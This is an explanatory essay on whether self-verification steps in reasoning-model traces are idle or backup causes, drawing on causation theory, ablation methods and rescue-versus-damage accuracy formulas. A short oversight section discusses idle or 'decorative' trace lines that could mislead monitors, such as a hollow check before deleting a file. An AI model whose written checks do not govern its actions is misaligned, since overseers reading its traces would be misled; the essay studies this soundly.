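# Self-verification steps in reasoning models as backup causes that matter when earlier reasoning fails

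## What self-verification steps are and why they look idle

A self-verification step is a passage in which a language model checks something it has already written, usually after a phrase such as "let me check". These steps are a regular feature of reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer. In its programmers' guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI describes this reasoning as tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that come before the response. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that ordinary language models also re-examine their work now and then, mostly to little effect, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing the task well, makes them do it far more often.

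A trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and a run is one pass from question to final answer. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can contain different reasoning and end in different answers. To study a trace, researchers divide it into steps, but they define a step differently. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each line as a step, while *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence as one.

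### The same check in two invented runs

Suppose we ask a model how many seats organisers can sell in a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats if they hold back 39. Here are two runs it might produce.

| | Run without a slip | Run with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. |
| Step 2 | 408 − 39 = 369, so they can sell 369 seats. | 398 − 39 = 359, so they can sell 359 seats. |
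| Step 3 | Let me check. 369 + 39 = 408, and 408 ÷ 24 = 17. That matches the 17 rows. | Let me check. 359 + 39 = 398, and 398 ÷ 24 is about 16.6. It should be 17. In fact 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408, and 408 − 39 = 369. |
| Final answer | 369 | 369 |

A candidate answer is any answer to the question that appears in the trace. In the run without a slip, the first one is 369, at step 2. The 408 at step 1 doesn't count because it is the number of seats in the hall, which is only an intermediate result. The first candidate answer marks the end of the first attempt, and in both runs the check comes straight after it. Checks can also come earlier. For example, a model might test the 408 before subtracting. Long and colleagues concentrate on these earlier checks, made while the reasoning is still under way.

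The check is confirmatory in the run where the first attempt was sound, because it left 369 unchanged. It is corrective in the run with a slip, because it replaced a wrong result with a right one. Both runs end at 369, so a reader who sees only the final answers can't tell which run needed the check. The run with a slip still counts as a failing run, meaning one whose reasoning is wrong before the check begins, regardless of its final answer.

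A "confirmatory" check may have had nothing to find, or it may have missed an error. Suppose step 3 in the run with a slip had read only "359 + 39 = 398, good". The addition is right, but the check is too weak to expose the bad multiplication, so the wrong answer survives. Kang and colleagues count this as confirmatory too, because the answer did not change. Some checks fit neither label. They can contain a slip of their own and turn a right answer into a wrong one, or they can replace one wrong answer with another.

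A check also differs from a new approach. If a model starts to count the seats row by row, writes "this is slow, multiply instead" and begins again, it has changed its plan without testing any result. Long and colleagues call this a rethink and call a check a recheck. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A model that works out 17 × 24 a second time, as 20 × 24 less 3 × 24, has used a new method, but if it does so to see whether 408 was right, it is checking. Long and colleagues used a language model to sort the steps and let it leave ambiguous cases unclassified. Kang and colleagues don't make this distinction and count everything after the first candidate answer as reflection, including new approaches. The two papers' figures therefore cover overlapping but different behaviour and can't be compared directly.

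### Taking a step out to see whether it matters

Researchers usually find out whether part of a system does anything by removing it, a method called ablation. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the term's use for technical systems to Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who proposed removing a component and observing the effect on performance. The method is modelled on older work in neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that if damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in some behaviour, neuroscientists assume that the region helps to produce that behaviour. In an artificial network, the experimenter does the damage on purpose, for example by setting the output of some units to zero.

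Experimenters can treat a written step the same way, because a reasoning model reads its own trace as it writes. Bogdan and colleagues, who list "self checking" as one of eight types of sentence, study how including or excluding a sentence changes the later reasoning and the final answer. An experimenter can delete a check, stop the trace at the first candidate answer and ask for the final answer there, or leave the check in place and change its numbers. These operations are not equivalent (a trace with a missing step is unusual input for a model), but each compares a run that has the check with one where the check is missing or altered.

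Such a comparison shows whether the component is, in the words of *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), "necessary for the observed behavior". The word "observed" matters because the same step can be unnecessary in one run and necessary in another. In both the run with a slip and the run without one, step 3 tests the candidate answer by adding back the 39 seats and dividing by 24. If step 3 is deleted from the run without a slip, the answer is still 369. If it is deleted from the run with a slip, the answer becomes 359, unless the model happens to notice the mistake while writing its final answer. A result of "no change" therefore shows that the check was unnecessary in the run tested, but not what it would have done in a run that went differently.

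### The puzzle

In practice, most checks confirm the earlier reasoning, so deleting them from a large batch of runs will change average accuracy only a little. This small change can make the checks seem idle, as if the model writes them because training has made it write that way and would have given the same answer without them.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, call steps with little influence on the answer "decorative", and their opening example is a self-verification step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a model's internal activity to estimate when it had settled on an answer. They describe much of the text after that point as "confabulated" continuation, during which the settled answer never changed. This is weaker evidence about checks in particular than it sounds. They select these steps because the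 internal signal hardly changes during them, so one would largely expect the answer to stay the same. The category also includes any text that continues after the answer has settled, whether or not it checks anything. Li and colleagues say that the label describes a pattern in time and is not a strong claim that the steps do nothing.

The view that self-verification steps are idle also leaves a correlation unexplained. Models that write longer traces tend to be more accurate, and a fair part of the extra length is re-examination. Kang and colleagues ask why reflection is associated with accuracy if it rarely changes answers. One possible explanation is that checking has no direct effect and merely accompanies other things that help.

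The rival claim is that checks are backups, which make no difference while the main process works but would if it failed. On this view, the check in the run without a slip is like the check in the run with one, except that it had no error to correct. We would then expect working checks to have the small average effect observed in a model that mostly gets its first attempt right.

That claim is about failing runs, and it could be false, so we first need to find out whether checks do rescue such runs. The invented trace shows what a rescue would look like, but it is no evidence that rescues happen at a useful rate. A check might repeat the original error, writing 17 × 4 = 58 a second time, or it might test only the easy part of the working. A model might also write out a correct check and then give the wrong answer anyway. If checks usually fail in these ways on failing runs, then they are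 idle there too, and calling them backups would overstate what they do.

To measure whether a check rescued a run, a researcher has to know that the run was already wrong before the check began. She also has to estimate how the run would have ended without the check, since a model can recover from an error by another route. Waiting for a model to make its own mistakes is slow when the model is good, since failing runs may be a small share of the total. Planting mistakes in the trace is faster, but a planted mistake may be easier or harder to find than one the model makes itself.

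### Cost and oversight

Checks cost money because they use reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature in its Claude models, states that customers pay for these tokens as output, even when they never receive the text. OpenAI bills the same way, and its guide states that a single response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

Much of this checking comes late in the trace. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced between 41 and 52 per cent of their reasoning tokens after the point at which they would first have given their final answer if made to answer. That range is best read as an upper limit on how many tokens early stopping could eliminate, because nobody can identify the point until the run is over, and a model that has reached the right answer may still drop it and return to it later. These later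 tokens include rephrasing and new derivations as well as checks.

Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues both use their findings to build methods that cut re-examination short. If checks are idle, these methods save money and lose nothing. But if checks are backups, some of the saving comes from cutting checks in runs that were going wrong, and a small fall in average accuracy could reflect a large fall on those runs. Long and colleagues in effect allow for this by arguing for checking hard where errors are likely and sparingly elsewhere, which makes sense only if checks do some good where errors occur.

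Self-verification steps also matter for oversight, because people and monitoring models increasingly read traces to judge whether a system reasoned competently and safely. As Zhao and colleagues observe, a step that has no effect on the outcome can mislead whoever inspects it. Suppose a trace contains the line "check that nobody still needs this file: nobody does", and the model then deletes the file. If the line is idle, the model would have deleted the file even if somebody had needed it, whereas if the line is a backup, the model would have kept it. A model with the idle check is much more dangerous to run unsupervised with access to files, but the trace and outcome are the same in both cases, and removing the line from this one run would not distinguish them.

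### Why most of the evidence comes from open models and mathematics

Experiments of this kind need the full trace, which the developers of closed models seldom release. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, though customers can get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also offers summaries in place of the raw text, and Google describes its thought summaries in similar terms in *Gemini thinking*. A summary can leave out a check or merge three into one, and experimenters cannot delete a line from the original trace without access to it. They can get full traces from open models, because anyone can run the published network. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells firms that host its open model to return the raw reasoning by default, but says that its own hosted models will not offer it for the time being.

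Open models can be large. Those that Zhao and colleagues tested have up to 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But the pool of tested models is narrow in other ways. Kang and colleagues studied eight models, and Long and colleagues studied four, three of which were also in the Kang study. The agreement between the two papers is therefore less independent than it looks.

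Both papers also use only mathematics problems. These have one right answer, so a program can compare each candidate answer with it, and the researcher can easily tell whether a run was already failing when the check began. In an essay or a legal opinion, it is much harder to tell where the first attempt ended or whether it was wrong. Li and colleagues did include logic puzzles, planning and science questions, but they studied when a model settles on its answer, not checks as such.

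## What it means for an idle step to be a backup cause

The usual way to decide whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) gave this old idea its standard modern form, in which the first event is a cause of the second if both occurred and the second would not have occurred without the first. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. An ablation experiment is a practical version of this test.

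In the run without a slip, the check fails the test because the model ends at 369 with or without the check. This doesn't rule out the check as a cause, since some obvious causes also fail the test.

### Two rocks and a window

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock would break it. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the window, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Her throw caused the window to break, but the breaking did not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the window a moment later anyway. This is called preemption, in which one event causes an effect before another event that would otherwise have caused it.

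If both rocks strike at the same instant, the breaking of the window is overdetermined. Neither throw makes a difference by itself, and the timing doesn't single out either one as the cause. If the counterfactual test defined causation, neither throw would have caused the window to break. Philosophers disagree about what to say instead. Schaffer lists McDermott among those who count each factor as a cause, and Lewis among those who count only the two together. In 1973 Lewis left such cases out, saying he had no firm opinions about them.

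Lewis dealt with preemption by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each link depends on the one before. This works well when the backup stops early. In an example from *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007), an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The death does not depend on the first assassin's act, but it does depend on the poison in the cup, which was there because of him. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

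*Counterfactuals and Causation*, by Collins, Hall and Paul, explains why this repair fails in the case of the rocks. Billy's rock is in the air the whole time, so the window would still have broken if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight. No link in her chain therefore has the dependence Lewis needs.

Chains also give an odd result for the run with a slip. The slip led to the correction, which led to the right answer, so by Lewis's rule the slip was a cause of the right answer. But without the slip, the model would have reached the right answer sooner. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a similar case from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. His survival depends on the ducking, which depends on the boulder, but few of us would say that the boulder caused him to survive.

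### The fielder and the wall

A check is meant to prevent something bad, but it can be hard to say what prevented an outcome when a backup would also have prevented it. In "Redundant Causation" (1995), Michael McDermott imagines that he catches a cricket ball. A brick wall stands behind him in the ball's path, and a window is behind the wall. Asked whether the catch prevented the ball from hitting the window, most people first say no, because the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then points out that he and the wall together kept the window safe, and asks which of the two did it. Because the wall never touched the ball, people tend to change their minds and credit the catch.

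John Collins, in "Preemptive Prevention", compares the wall with a second fielder who leaps behind the first, ready to take the catch if the first misses. In this case, common sense readily credits the first fielder. As Collins and colleagues summarise the proposal, our willingness to give credit depends on how far-fetched it is to suppose that the backup is absent or fails. Supposing that the second fielder drops the catch is less far-fetched than supposing that the ball passes through a brick wall, since fielders often drop catches.

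In a trace, a sound first attempt is like the first fielder, and the check is like whatever stands behind. Hardly anyone would credit the second fielder with a catch he didn't make, so a defender of checks shouldn't ask for that kind of credit. It still matters a good deal which sort of backup a check is. If checks caught every error, the final answer would be safe whatever happened in the first attempt. If they miss errors, as the weak check "359 + 39 = 398, good" did, they are more like fielders, and some may be very poor ones.

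### Testing a cause under altered circumstances

In "Causes and Explanations" (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offer a way to find causes that the simple test misses. They describe a situation with variables and equations, then look for circumstances in which the effect would depend on the suspected cause. In the window example, the simple test misses Suzy's throw because Billy's rock would have broken the window if she hadn't thrown. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never struck the glass and take away Suzy's throw, the window stays whole, which shows that her throw was a cause.

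We can describe a check in the same way, with four variables that are each either true or false:

- F: the first attempt is right.
- K: the trace contains a working check, one that would find an error and lead to its repair.
- R: the check produces a correction.
- A: the final answer is right.

Two equations connect them:

- R = K and not F
- A = F or R

If K is always true, these have the same form as Hitchcock's equations for the poisoned coffee. The first attempt takes the place of the assassin and the correction takes the place of his backup. (The model leaves out checks that spoil a right answer, and it assumes that the check works.)

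In the run without a slip, F and K are true, R is false and A is true. Making K false changes nothing, because A is true through F alone. If F were false, however, the check would produce a correction and the answer would be right with K true, whereas with K false there would be no correction and the answer would be wrong. Calling the check a backup cause means that the answer depends on it under a condition that did not hold in this run.

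Under Halpern and Pearl's full definition, the check was not a cause of the right answer in the run without a slip. The definition restricts which altered circumstances count, since otherwise almost anything could qualify as a cause. One restriction is that the effect must survive in the altered circumstances even if we return other variables on the causal path to their actual values. In the run without a slip, no correction happened, so R was false. If we make the first attempt wrong, keep the check and set R back to false, the answer is wrong, so the check does not qualify. The first attempt does qualify, because the answer is wrong if we hold R at false and make F false.

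This verdict depends on treating the correction as an event separate from the check. Without R, the second equation becomes A = F or K, and the case looks like two rocks striking together, with the check as a cause alongside the first attempt. Hitchcock concedes that choosing a suitable model is "more a matter of art than science". The choice is fairly easy here, because a trace can contain a check without a correction, and a model that cannot represent this difference leaves out what the argument is about. Accounts of this general kind remain contested. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that their analysis, which does not rely on counterfactual dependence, handles more cases than any of these accounts.

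### The check runs every time

Hitchcock's second assassin acts only if the first one fails, whereas a model writes out a check whether or not its first attempt was sound. Only the correction depends on there being an error. Collins's second fielder is more like a check than McDermott's wall is, because he leaps on every throw, although he catches nothing when the first fielder succeeds.

A self-verification step uses compute and can change the answer on every run, including runs where the earlier reasoning was correct. This makes it different from a wall behind a fielder, which would stop the ball if he missed it but can't make him drop it. A check that contains an error can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it can do harm even if it would catch a mistake when the earlier reasoning fails.

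### Three claims about a check

People who argue that checks matter may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The statement "the check caused this correct answer" is a claim about one run. It is true of the run with a slip, provided the model would not have noticed the error some other way, and on the analysis above it is false of the run without one. Hitchcock observes that we need such judgements mainly when we assign responsibility after the fact. He separates them from what he calls causal structure, the pattern of what would happen under various interventions, which is enough for prediction. In the coffee case, we can predict from this pattern that removing the first assassin would not save the victim, whichever assassin we blame.

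The claim that the check makes the model reliable covers many runs, including runs that go wrong. Lewis notes that measurement and control both involve dependence across a wide range of alternatives. A barometer measures air pressure only if its reading would have been different at a different pressure. If it is stuck at a number that happens to be right today, its reading is correct but it does not measure pressure. Similarly, a check that ends in "that matches" is informative only if it would have ended differently for a wrong candidate answer.

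Lewis holds that a person controls an outcome only if the outcome depends on what she does and what she does depends on the outcome she wants. Similarly, a check is useful only if its verdict depends on whether the earlier result is right and the final answer depends on the verdict. An experimenter can test the link from verdict to answer on a run with no errors by changing the check so that it reports one. If the model then abandons its right answer, the answer does depend on the check's content, even though deleting the check would have changed nothing. This fits Lewis's later theory in *Causation as Influence* (2004), on which one event causes another roughly when changes in how the first happens change how the second happens. But a model that changes its answer after a false alarm may still write "that matches" after a real mistake, so the link from error to verdict needs a separate test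 on runs that contain errors.

*The check is part of what guides the model's action.* This claim is also about a single run, but it concerns the control under which the model produced the answer. It can be true even when the check changed nothing. If the check in this run tested only the easy part of the working, the claim can be false even though the model's checks make it more reliable overall. Most of the philosophical support for the claim comes from two discussions of people who could have intervened and did not.

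### The coasting driver and standby control

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver may still be guiding the car, because he is prepared to step in if it begins to drift and could do so reasonably effectively.

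Frankfurt's wider view is that behaviour is purposive when something would compensate for forces that might push it off course, but that alone does not make it an action. Carter, discussing the paper, gives Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The movement is purposive, but the person does not guide it. Experiments on checks are unlikely to show whether a language model is an agent that guides anything as a driver does. The backup claim requires only the weaker idea that the process producing the answer includes something that would correct it.

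Philip Pettit reaches a similar position from economics. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, although people mostly follow habit and custom and seldom calculate what they stand to gain. In "The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus" (1995), Pettit suggests that self-interest can exercise a standby or "virtual" control. People follow a habit as long as they lose little by it. When they begin to lose too much, they notice and stop to think about their own interests. Self-interest therefore limits what they do even when they aren't thinking about it.

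Both examples face a good objection. Gravity moved the car down the hill, and habit produced the behaviour on an ordinary day. Having the driver or self-interest in reserve explains why things would have gone much the same way if something had disturbed them, but not why they happened. Likewise, in the run without a slip, the arithmetic in the first two steps explains why the answer was 369, and the check seems to explain nothing about it.

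Pettit largely accepts this. He uses virtual self-interest to explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient, meaning that it would persist through various shocks, and not to explain how the pattern arose. A defender of checks can likewise give up the claim that the check caused this correct answer and keep the claims about reliability and guidance, since both concern what would have happened if the first attempt had gone wrong. Those are also the claims that matter to someone deciding whether to let a model delete files unsupervised.

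Frankfurt's own work shows how easily the two kinds of claim are confused. In 1969 he imagined a man who stands ready to force someone else to act in a certain way but never has to, because the other person does it unprompted. Frankfurt argued that this unused readiness plays no part in the act, so the person who acts is responsible for it even though he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance view of 1978, and the man in the background does seem similar to the coasting driver. One can reduce the tension by saying that readiness bears on who controls an outcome and not on why it occurred, but then the man in the background seems to share control of an act that Frankfurt wanted to credit entirely to someone else. The coasting driver is therefore a helpful model of what a backup is, but an unreliable basis for conclusions about who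 or what deserves credit.

Readiness also has to be effective. If the brake line is cut, the driver may be alert and prepared to brake, but the car's speed is not under his guidance. On a gentle slope he might never find out, and a passenger watching him could not tell either. A model that regularly writes "let me check" shows the same outward readiness. We need to test whether its checks would find an error and change the answer, because Frankfurt's and Pettit's arguments cannot settle that. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, since checks might often repair slips in arithmetic but hardly ever repair a misreading of the question.

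### Why removing one part at a time misses backups

Mueller applies these puzzles to interpretability research, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, typically by ablating one component at a time. Mueller argues that researchers who do this assume the counterfactual theory of causation, so their method has the same flaw. When several components could each produce an effect, altering them one at a time will systematically miss some of them.

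Suppose two neurons both raise the activity of a third, and either one alone can raise it almost to its ceiling, so the two together raise it only slightly more. Removing just one makes little difference, so a researcher who tests each in turn may conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show that they do. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve this problem, because the measured effects are still small and researchers generally discard components whose effects fall below some threshold.

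The method keeps the search manageable but can miss a few causes, and Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the method will consistently miss those kinds. Engineers can often remove a fair part of a trained network without much loss of performance, which is some reason to expect redundancy.

Mueller's clearest examples of preemption in language models are backup heads, components that take over when an experimenter disables others. According to Mueller, simple ablation would find the active component in these cases and miss only the backup. This seems true only if the backup compensates in part, or if the researcher measures the active component's own contribution separately from the final output. If the backup compensated completely, removing the active component would leave the output unchanged, just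 as removing Suzy's throw leaves the window broken.

Mueller recommends looking for redundant causes by disabling components that researchers have already identified and checking whether others begin to matter. Mueller also recommends testing components in combination, activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active, and using more varied inputs. A large network has too many combinations to test them all, so researchers would have to search selectively.

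Mueller's reasoning about components inside a network also applies to written steps, though they are a different kind of thing. Deleting a check after a sound first attempt is like removing the backup while the main cause is still working. Disabling the main cause would mean making the first attempt fail, then comparing runs with and without the check. Activating an inactive component would mean inserting a check into a trace that lacks one. Varying the inputs would mean including questions hard enough for the model to get wrong by itself.

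Checks may also back up one another. Suppose that in a failing run, two checks follow a slip and either would expose it. Deleting one check doesn't change the answer, because the other still repairs the slip, but with neither check the model would answer wrongly. An experimenter who deletes only one step at a time could therefore find every check idle on exactly the runs where checking matters, and would have to delete the checks together to see their effect.

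Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Mueller's argument is a reason to distrust a finding of "no effect" from a single deletion, but it is not evidence that a backup exists in any particular case, since deleting a check that does nothing would produce the same finding.

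## How an average can hide an effect on failing runs

Deleting a useless check or a rarely needed backup can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. To tell them apart, we have to measure accuracy separately on runs where the earlier reasoning succeeded and runs where it failed.

Let p be the accuracy of the first attempt, meaning the share of runs whose first candidate answer is right. The rescue rate r is the share of failing runs that end right because of the check. The damage rate d is the share of initially right runs that end wrong because of it. Failing runs make up 1 − p of the total and the check rescues a fraction r of them, which adds (1 − p)r to accuracy. It also spoils a fraction d of the runs that started right, which takes away pd. So:

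average effect = (1 − p)r − pd

In an invented batch of 1,000 runs, 950 first attempts are right and 50 are wrong. The example assumes for now that only the check can change an answer after the first attempt. The check corrects 20 of the 50 wrong answers, a rescue rate of 40 per cent, and spoils 2 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy rises from 95.0 to 96.8 per cent, an average effect of only 1.8 points, but the number of wrong answers falls by more than a third, from 50 to 32. The check makes no difference to the other 978 runs, so a researcher who deleted it from randomly chosen runs would have to try about 45, on average, to see one outcome change.

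The average effect also depends only on the difference between the number of runs rescued and the number damaged, which is 18 here. A check that rescued 18 runs and damaged none would produce the same 1.8 points, and so would one that rescued all 50 failing runs and damaged 32. The average effect can be zero at any rescue rate, provided that the check damages as many runs as it rescues.

### What published totals leave open

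*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies this reasoning to an experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong before the review, so it corrected between none and nine of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 others. The rescue rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. In another version, GPT-4 revised only the answers that were known to be wrong, and the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. This review could not spoil a right answer, so it must have corrected four wrong ones.

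Matched records of each answer before and after review remove the ambiguity. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models and examined the matched records of two of them on 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before review and 533 after, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216, but this small loss came from 27 recoveries and 31 spoiled answers. Judged by average accuracy alone, review looks idle in both models, though it was idle only in OLMo. (Many of the Phi traces hit a length limit before they were complete, so some of the changes may come from unfinished reasoning.)

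Newer models show the same pattern. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether errors in a simulator undermined a recommendation and then reviewed their judgements. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 judgements and made 15 new errors, for a gain of one point. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and made 10 new errors, for a gain of 12 points.

In all these experiments, the model reviewed a finished answer in response to a prompt. The formula also applies to a check that a model writes unprompted inside its trace, but the rates may be quite different.

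### The break-even condition

Checking raises average accuracy only if (1 − p)r is greater than pd. Rearranged, the condition is:

r/d > p/(1 − p)

When half of all first attempts are right, the rescue rate only has to exceed the damage rate. When 75 per cent are right, it must be more than 3 times the damage rate, and at 95 per cent, more than 19 times. The invented check easily meets even the 95 per cent requirement, because its rescue rate is 190 times its damage rate. As Reitich points out, a rescue rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so at 95 per cent accuracy no rescue rate can make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19.

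The same check can therefore help one model and harm another. Here is a check that rescues 40 per cent of failing runs and damages 5 per cent of the rest:

| First-attempt accuracy | Points gained by rescue | Points lost to damage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 | 2.5 | +17.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 3.75 | +6.25 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.75 | −2.75 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a real example of the bottom half of the table. It repaired 27 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.5 per cent of its right ones. The ratio of these two rates is about 11, but at the model's accuracy, it needed a ratio of more than 12 to repair as many answers as it spoiled.

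Average effects are also a poor way to compare models. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K from revising its answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained only 6.5. But the DeepSeek model was better at revising. It corrected 48 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 35 per cent for Llama, and made 4 per cent of its right answers wrong, compared with 19 per cent for Llama. Llama gained more because only 17 per cent of its initial answers were right, so it had far more to correct.

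The formula gives a rescued run and a damaged run equal weight, which is not always appropriate. Zhang gives a version that weights each damaged run λ times as heavily as each rescued one, though all the experiments set λ to 1. The weighting multiplies the break-even ratio by λ, so at 95 per cent accuracy, setting λ to 3 raises the ratio from 19 to 57.

### Confidence Level and Critique Score

An earlier form of this split comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their Confidence Level, or CL, is the probability that the answer is right after self-correction if it was right before. Their Critique Score, or CS, is the probability that it is right afterwards if it was wrong before. In this notation:

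accuracy after = (accuracy before × CL) + ((1 − accuracy before) × CS)

If we ignore what would have happened without the review, CL is 1 − d and CS is r. Substituting these and subtracting the initial accuracy gives the formula for the average effect. Regardless of how the model works, the formula holds for any set of runs in which we know whether each answer was right before and after the review.

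To combine the two measures into a single score, Yang and colleagues assume that CS is never higher than the initial accuracy and that CL is never lower. This sets a lowest and a highest possible accuracy after review, and the score is the model's position between the two. They say that their experiments support the assumption, but one of their results contradicts it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, GPT-4 Turbo had an initial accuracy of 85.0 per cent and a CL of only 81.7. The combined score is therefore best read with some caution, but CL and CS themselves are unaffected.

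Their results also show that it is hard to raise the rescue rate alone, because a prompt that makes a model more willing to abandon wrong answers tends to make it more willing to abandon right ones too. When they asked Llama3-8B-Instruct each GSM8K question again, it repaired 44.9 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3 per cent of its right ones. When they asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider, it repaired 47.9 per cent but spoiled 22.3 per cent. With 71 per cent of first answers right, the formula gives a gain of about 7 percentage points for repeating the question and a loss of about 2 for asking the model whether it was sure and telling it to reconsider.

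A low CS may mean that the model keeps a wrong answer it could have corrected, or that the question is too hard for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot separate the two explanations.

### Checking again and again

If one round of checking helps, more rounds might help further. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what would happen if CL and CS stayed the same in every round. Each round's accuracy would follow from the one before by the equation above. It would stop changing once rescues and damages balanced, which happens at:

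CS/(1 − CL + CS), or r/(r + d)

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and its final level by CL − CS. After t rounds, accuracy is the final level minus (CL − CS)^t times the original distance.

The final level, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is a ceiling only for a model that starts below it. It is equivalent to the break-even point and does not depend on the model's initial accuracy. The check in the table, with r at 40 per cent and d at 5 per cent, has a final level of about 89 per cent. A model that starts at 75 per cent would rise towards that level, and one that starts at 95 per cent would fall towards it. Yang and colleagues observed such a decline when they repeatedly asked Llama3-8B-Instruct whether it was sure.

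The theory assumes that the model is given only its latest answer in each round, and that CL and CS are constant over rounds. Yang and colleagues found CL and CS nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and their predicted curves closely matched the results of five real rounds on the combinations of models and tasks they tested.

There is good reason to doubt that this holds generally, because the first round corrects the easy cases and the rescue rate then falls. In the invented batch, the theory predicts a final accuracy of 99.5 per cent, because the check does so little damage. But the 20 rescued runs may have contained arithmetic slips, while the other 30 contained misreadings that the model never notices. A second round would then rescue none of those 30, and accuracy would stay near 96.8 per cent.

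Several other experiments support this. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repaired their own programs, and whether they recovered depended overwhelmingly on the task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised answers up to five times and gained almost no new information after the first revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tracked drafts that were still unsuccessful after four revisions. The more often a draft had repeated earlier output, the lower its odds of success in the next four revisions, even after controlling for the state of the current draft.

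The theory fits a reasoning trace even less well, because the model can reread everything it has written, including its earlier checks. Yang and colleagues say their theory does not cover long chains of reasoning. For checks in a trace, the ceiling is mainly a reminder that repeated checking can do harm unless the damage rate is very low.

### Rescues that would have happened anyway

Some runs with a wrong first answer recover without the check correcting it, though we have assumed so far that none do. If we count every recovery as a rescue by the check, we overstate how many runs it rescued.

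Suppose 25 of the 50 failing runs end right with the check, but 5 would have ended right without it. The observed rescue rate is 50 per cent, but the formula should use the causal rescue rate, which is 50 − 10 = 40 per cent. The damage rate needs the same correction. If 3 of the 950 initially right runs end wrong with the check and 1 would have done so anyway, the check is responsible for 2.

A researcher who compared only first and final answers would see right answers rise from 950 to 972, an apparent effect of 2.2 points. But 954 would have been right without the check, so the true average effect is still 1.8 points. CL and CS also compare answers before and after a review, so a researcher needs runs without the review to know how much of the change it caused.

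Guessing and scoring errors can also inflate the observed recovery rate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* used questions with four options. Once a wrong answer is ruled out, a random guess among the other three will be right 33.3 per cent of the time, without any insight into the error. A scoring error can occur when the program that extracts answers can't parse the first answer but can parse the second. It then records a wrong answer followed by a right one, even if the model's answer never changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated such cases from changes of content in small and medium-sized models, and attributed nearly all of the swing between apparent gains and losses to format.

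### Which runs belong together

To measure a check's effect on failing runs, we have to sort runs into groups by something the check can't change. We can sort by whether the first candidate answer is right, because that answer is fixed before the check begins. Failing runs with and without a check are then comparable, as long as nothing else about them differs. For a check partway through the reasoning, the equivalent rule is to sort by whether the reasoning was right just before the check.

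Sorting runs by their final answer makes the comparison invalid, because the check itself affects which group a run falls into. A run that ended wrong cannot have been rescued, so the rescue rate in that group is zero however good the check is. Likewise, the damage rate is zero among runs that ended right.

A less obvious mistake is to study only the runs in which the check reported an error. Suppose the check flags 25 of the 50 failing runs and mistakenly flags 4 of the 950 sound ones. It rescues 20 of the flagged runs and damages 2, so 22 of the 29 end right, or 76 per cent. Of the 971 runs it didn't flag, 98 per cent end right. The flagged runs do worse because most of them were wrong to start with, but someone who compared the two groups might conclude that finding errors makes a model less accurate. We also can't pick out a matching group from runs without the check, because nothing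 flagged those runs.

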